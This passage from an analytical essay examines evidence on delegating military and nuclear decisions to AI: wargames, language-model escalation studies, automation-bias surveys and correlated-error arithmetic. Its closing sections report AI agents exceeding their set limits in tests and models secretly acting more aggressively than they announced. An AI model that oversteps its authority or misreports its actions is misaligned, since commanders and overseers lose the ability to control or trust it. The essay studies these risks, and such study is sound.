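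The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". The report adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals of de-escalation.

Perhaps the most worrying result is that players gave the machines more freedom to look determined. Doing so gave away part of the decision to fire, which a government can keep if it raises its alert level instead. The other side might not notice the signal, because a software setting is hard to see from outside.

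A single game can show that a sequence of events is possible, but not how likely it is, and RAND called the study exploratory. Machines in a wargame perform only as well as its designers assume. For another RAND study, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues rewrote the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. Such games are therefore better evidence of how people respond to machines than of what the machines would do.

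### Language models as leaders

Researchers can use language models to let a real AI system make the choices. These models are very different from the software in a Patriot battery, and nobody is known to have given one the authority to fire. But militaries do use them to support decisions, so their advice matters.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an early study of this kind, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which each of five models played eight invented countries at once. According to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), most models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases led to nuclear use. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* later claimed that all five had been willing to recommend nuclear weapons, which goes further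 than that summary. Rivera's study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts (107 in the paper's first version) and language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. When the researchers had a model simulate a team's discussion, the imaginary advisers agreed with each other too easily, so they would be a poor substitute for a second human officer like the one on the submarine B-59. Describing the advisers as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

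### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known recent simulation. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) describes games in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led opposing nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

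In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and in 76 per cent at least one threatened a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. Threats rarely worked, as one side de-escalated only a quarter of the time after the other took a nuclear-level action, which could be just an alert.

Twelve of the games had a deadline, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in them. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because the deadline games used different scenarios. The pattern still matters for delegation, because a shortage of time is the usual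 reason for handing a decision to a machine. A model that seems cautious in tests without a deadline may be much less cautious in the situations for which a commander wants it.

A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises a feature that Payne added to represent miscommunication, technical failure and unauthorised action. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. This happened 46 times. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two the program escalated a lesser action that GPT-5.2 had chosen.

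The criticism is fair, because Payne's accidents could only make matters worse, while real forces also fail by doing too little, as the crew of *Stark* did. But the accidents reproduced one real problem quite well. Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident, so its opponent was in the same position as Washington after the loss of the U-2 over Cuba.

The figure of 95 per cent also makes nuclear strikes seem more frequent than they were. According to the LessWrong post, tactical nuclear strikes and more severe actions made up at most 11 per cent of any model's actions. An average game had about 31 actions. If each action independently had a one in ten chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96 per cent of games of that length would include at least one. A small risk on each decision becomes a near certainty over a long crisis, which is a reason to worry about delegating many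 decisions.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between language models provide data on language models, not people. They suspect that the models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. This is a good objection to using the games to predict what a president would do, but a weaker one when the question is whether to delegate to a model, because then the model's behaviour is what matters, whatever its cause.

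### The same model in three studies

Two studies from August 2026 tested similar behaviour in different ways, though neither repeated Payne's games. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models for the last move in a contest over an invented resource. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so launching guaranteed victory at no risk. Touchent told the models that the country's leaders expected to win, and the instructions never mentioned civilians or morality.

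Five of the models launched in most runs whatever the circumstances. For some of the others, the decision depended heavily on language. When its country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a separate test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and in 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. It also mentioned the moral consequences of a strike more often in Japanese. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, and Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

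Jensen and colleagues used a much larger set of questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation in a crisis, and eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, making up 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

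GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, with very different results.

| Study | The model's task | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country through many turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a fixed last turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Make one final move against a defenceless enemy | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

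The percentages are not directly comparable, because a game contains many decisions and an answer contains only one. A buyer would think the model reckless from the third row alone and very restrained from the last row alone. The instructions and the number of decisions probably explain much of the difference between those rows. An armed force would therefore have to test a model with the orders, information and time limits it would have in use, and retest it when any of them changed.

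The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Models also chose a nuclear option more often when they advised North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when they advised the United States (10 per cent). Some of that gap may be sensible, because the two countries have different forces and doctrines.

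The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so nobody can tell whether experts would be more consistent than the models. The models also could not choose to ask for more information or consult allies, because the list of responses did not include those options. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a model would ask before acting, which a commander deciding how much to delegate would most want to know.

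### How people respond to machines

Payne is more concerned about models that advise human strategists and shape their discussions than about governments giving AI control of their missiles. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). The influence of advisory models depends partly on how readily people defer to them.

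In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and gave some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. People's decisions also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and how competent the adviser was said to be.

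If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short introduction to an AI system could leave a crew more inclined to over-trust it than no introduction would. That would fit the automation bias among poorly trained Patriot crews. But Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew and did not train them, so people with a little knowledge may have differed in some other way that explains the result. The participants were also civilians who were not under attack.

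Delegating to a machine may also influence the enemy. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this in *Out of the Loop* (2025), with experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a crisis in which Russia threatened Estonia. In some versions, an automated system would carry out the Russian nuclear threat, and in others people kept control or the threat was vague. Automation could make the threat more credible and participants more willing to back down. The reasoning is that a leader who has handed the launch to a machine has less room to bluff than one who can still change his mind.

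This gives an aggressive government a reason to automate even if its machines are no better than its officers. But the other side has to believe that the system works, so a secret one, like Perimeter, cannot have this effect. Reading a story is also much easier than deciding under a real threat, when an MP would face party colleagues, allies and voters. The models in Payne's games were much less likely to yield than the participants in this experiment. Payne did not test automated threats, but a government that relied on such models for advice might not back down as the threatening side expected.

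Ordinary people seem to accept most military uses of AI but are wary of autonomous killing. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents judged how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite pictures to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The last use had the least support in every country, even though the question described it as a defence system, which probably made it sound more acceptable.

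General views of AI best predicted support for its military use. On a seven-point scale, each extra point of belief in AI's benefits went with 0.45 points more support, while each extra point of hawkishness went with 0.17. A moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions lowered support for the autonomous weapon but made almost no difference across all six uses combined. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country must not fall behind. The survey did not mention error rates or reaction times, so it does not show how many mistakes people would accept in return for a faster defence. It also left out countries at war, such as Ukraine, where opinions may be quite different.

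### Machines that react to each other

RAND's game raised the possibility that automated forces on both sides could respond to each other before any person intervened. The usual analogy is the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, and people who fear such an exchange sometimes call it a "flash war".

American regulators reconstructed the crash in a report that September. When traders were already nervous, a large investor used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its selling to the volume of trading, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and then began trading them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their total holdings by only about 200. The main American share index fell by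 nearly 1,000 points in all before recovering most of the loss within minutes.

Each program followed its own rules, and the crash came from the way those rules interacted, so no single program had to malfunction. The American and Soviet plans for answering a first attack could have interacted in a similar way in Cuba in 1962. The designer of a weapon can test it thoroughly and still not know how it will behave against an enemy's machine, because that machine is not available for testing.

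The analogy fails in several ways. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Two countries in a crisis have no exchange above them to stop both sides, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. In those respects war is more dangerous. But a missile takes seconds or minutes to arrive, and a trading program can send thousands of orders in that time. Launchers also have to reload, and weapons run out. Many defensive weapons fire only at objects coming towards them, and shooting down a missile does not in itself give the other side's machines a target.

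The number of shots in an exchange between machines depends on how readily they fire back, while their speed determines whether people can step in. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after each shot the other side's machine fires back with probability r, that this takes ten seconds, and that people need five minutes to understand what is happening and stop it. The exchange then lasts 1/(1−r) shots on average. If r is 0.9, that is ten shots, and about 96 per cent of exchanges end before anyone can intervene. If r is 0.5, the average is two shots.

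A government can lower r on its own side without a treaty. It could let its machines shoot down incoming missiles freely and fire back at the enemy's forces once, but require a person's order for a second shot at those forces. An exchange that the other side started would then stop after two shots, or three if the enemy answered, until somebody decided to continue. If the attack is real and large, the delay gives the enemy a few minutes of advantage.

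### Copies of the same system

Shared errors are a separate danger from fast reactions. Two copies of a program given the same input usually make the same mistake, while two officers looking at the same evidence may notice different things. In the earlier arithmetic, a local actor wrongly fired on 2 per cent of harmless contacts. If two such actors had to agree before firing and their errors were independent, they would fire on one in 2,500. If both were copies of the same program with the same data, the second copy would create false confidence and the rate would remain one in 50.

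Using copies of the same software across a whole force makes errors happen together, though their average number stays the same. Suppose that each of 100 batteries has a 1 per cent chance of misreading an unusual kind of aircraft. If their errors are independent, probably no more than one battery will fire wrongly. If they all run the same software and see the same thing, usually none will fire, but one time in a hundred they all will. An enemy could believe that one wrongful shot was an accident, but would be much less likely to believe that about a hundred.

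Language models complicate this, because copies of the same model often disagree. An armed force could ask a model the same question five times and send the question to a person unless all the answers matched. That rule would have sent a person more than half of the escalation questions in the study by Jensen and colleagues. Matching answers could still be wrong, since all five runs could share an error. In that study, Google's Gemini model was the most consistent on escalation and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

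Having the same model on both sides does not determine how a crisis will go either. In Payne's games, Claude playing itself reached a decisive result on the seventh turn, while GPT-5.2 playing itself continued for all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. The two games used different scenarios, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that two copies of a model can share restraint as well as aggression.

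### Machines that can afford to wait

The argument from speed usually assumes that waiting could be fatal. For an uncrewed ship or aircraft, it often isn't.

In the earlier model, the loss from a missed attack was 100, one contact in ten was hostile, and the centre was late nine times in ten. Under those assumptions, acting locally was better than asking. If the target is an uncrewed vessel and the loss is only 10, asking is better, with an average loss of about 1.0 compared with about 5.5 for acting locally. With the other numbers unchanged, asking is better whenever the loss from a missed attack is less than about 62.

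Erik Lin-Greenberg tested a related idea in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He had military and national security professionals play out a crisis in which an enemy shot down either an American drone or a crewed American aircraft. Players who lost the drone responded with more restraint. He studied how governments react to a loss, not whether the drone itself should have held fire, but his results support the idea that losing a machine leaves more time to think.

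A real case is consistent with this. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Kennedy also held back when the battery near Banes killed Major Anderson in 1962, but he faced much stronger pressure to retaliate.

RAND's game supports this argument but also gives reason for caution. Wong and her colleagues had wondered whether machines might destroy each other without anyone caring much. In the game, the crisis went on until people died, and after the first deaths, Wong said, "It was a different game". So losing machines may reduce the pressure to retaliate at first but not stop the conflict from escalating. The report also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an enemy knows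 that killing people has consequences. Governments may be more willing to send drones into dangerous places, and their enemies more willing to shoot at them, which would mean more incidents even if each one was less serious.

The two arguments apply to different machines. A missile defence system protecting a city or a crowded ship cannot wait, whether or not it has a crew. A patrol drone protecting only itself can wait, and its designers could order it to retreat, keep filming or accept its own destruction, which no commander would want to order a human crew to do.

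### Staying within the authority given

A patrol drone with orders to hold fire is safe only if it obeys them. A simple program will follow a fixed limit if its sensors work and its programmers made no mistakes. An AI agent, a model that chooses its own steps as it works through a task, is harder to predict. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had exceeded the limits set for them in tests and affected organisations outside the tests. The agents were not controlling weapons, but their actions were unauthorised in the military sense.

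Payne's games also bear on command by negation, which works only if subordinates announce their actions honestly. The models' actions matched their announcements about 70 per cent of the time. Claude's matched in 84 per cent of minor moves. At middle levels of escalation, which included its first nuclear strikes, Claude went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time, and at the highest levels it did so 60 per cent of the time. If a ship's captain reported to an admiral this way, the admiral's veto would often fail to stop the most serious actions.

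The comparison is limited because Claude made those announcements to an enemy, in a game whose rules allowed bluffing, and it might well be more honest with its own commander. None of these studies gave a model a superior whose permission it needed. A more useful experiment would include such a superior, set a limit that the model could break to win, and compare what the model told the superior with what it did.

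Until such tests exist, a written instruction is a weak safeguard for any agent that can act in the world. Touchent's results add to the doubt about such instructions, because changing the language a model reasoned in changed whether it launched. A coded lock like those on nuclear weapons could keep an agent from firing without a person's approval, but waiting for approval would bring back the delay the agent was supposed to remove.
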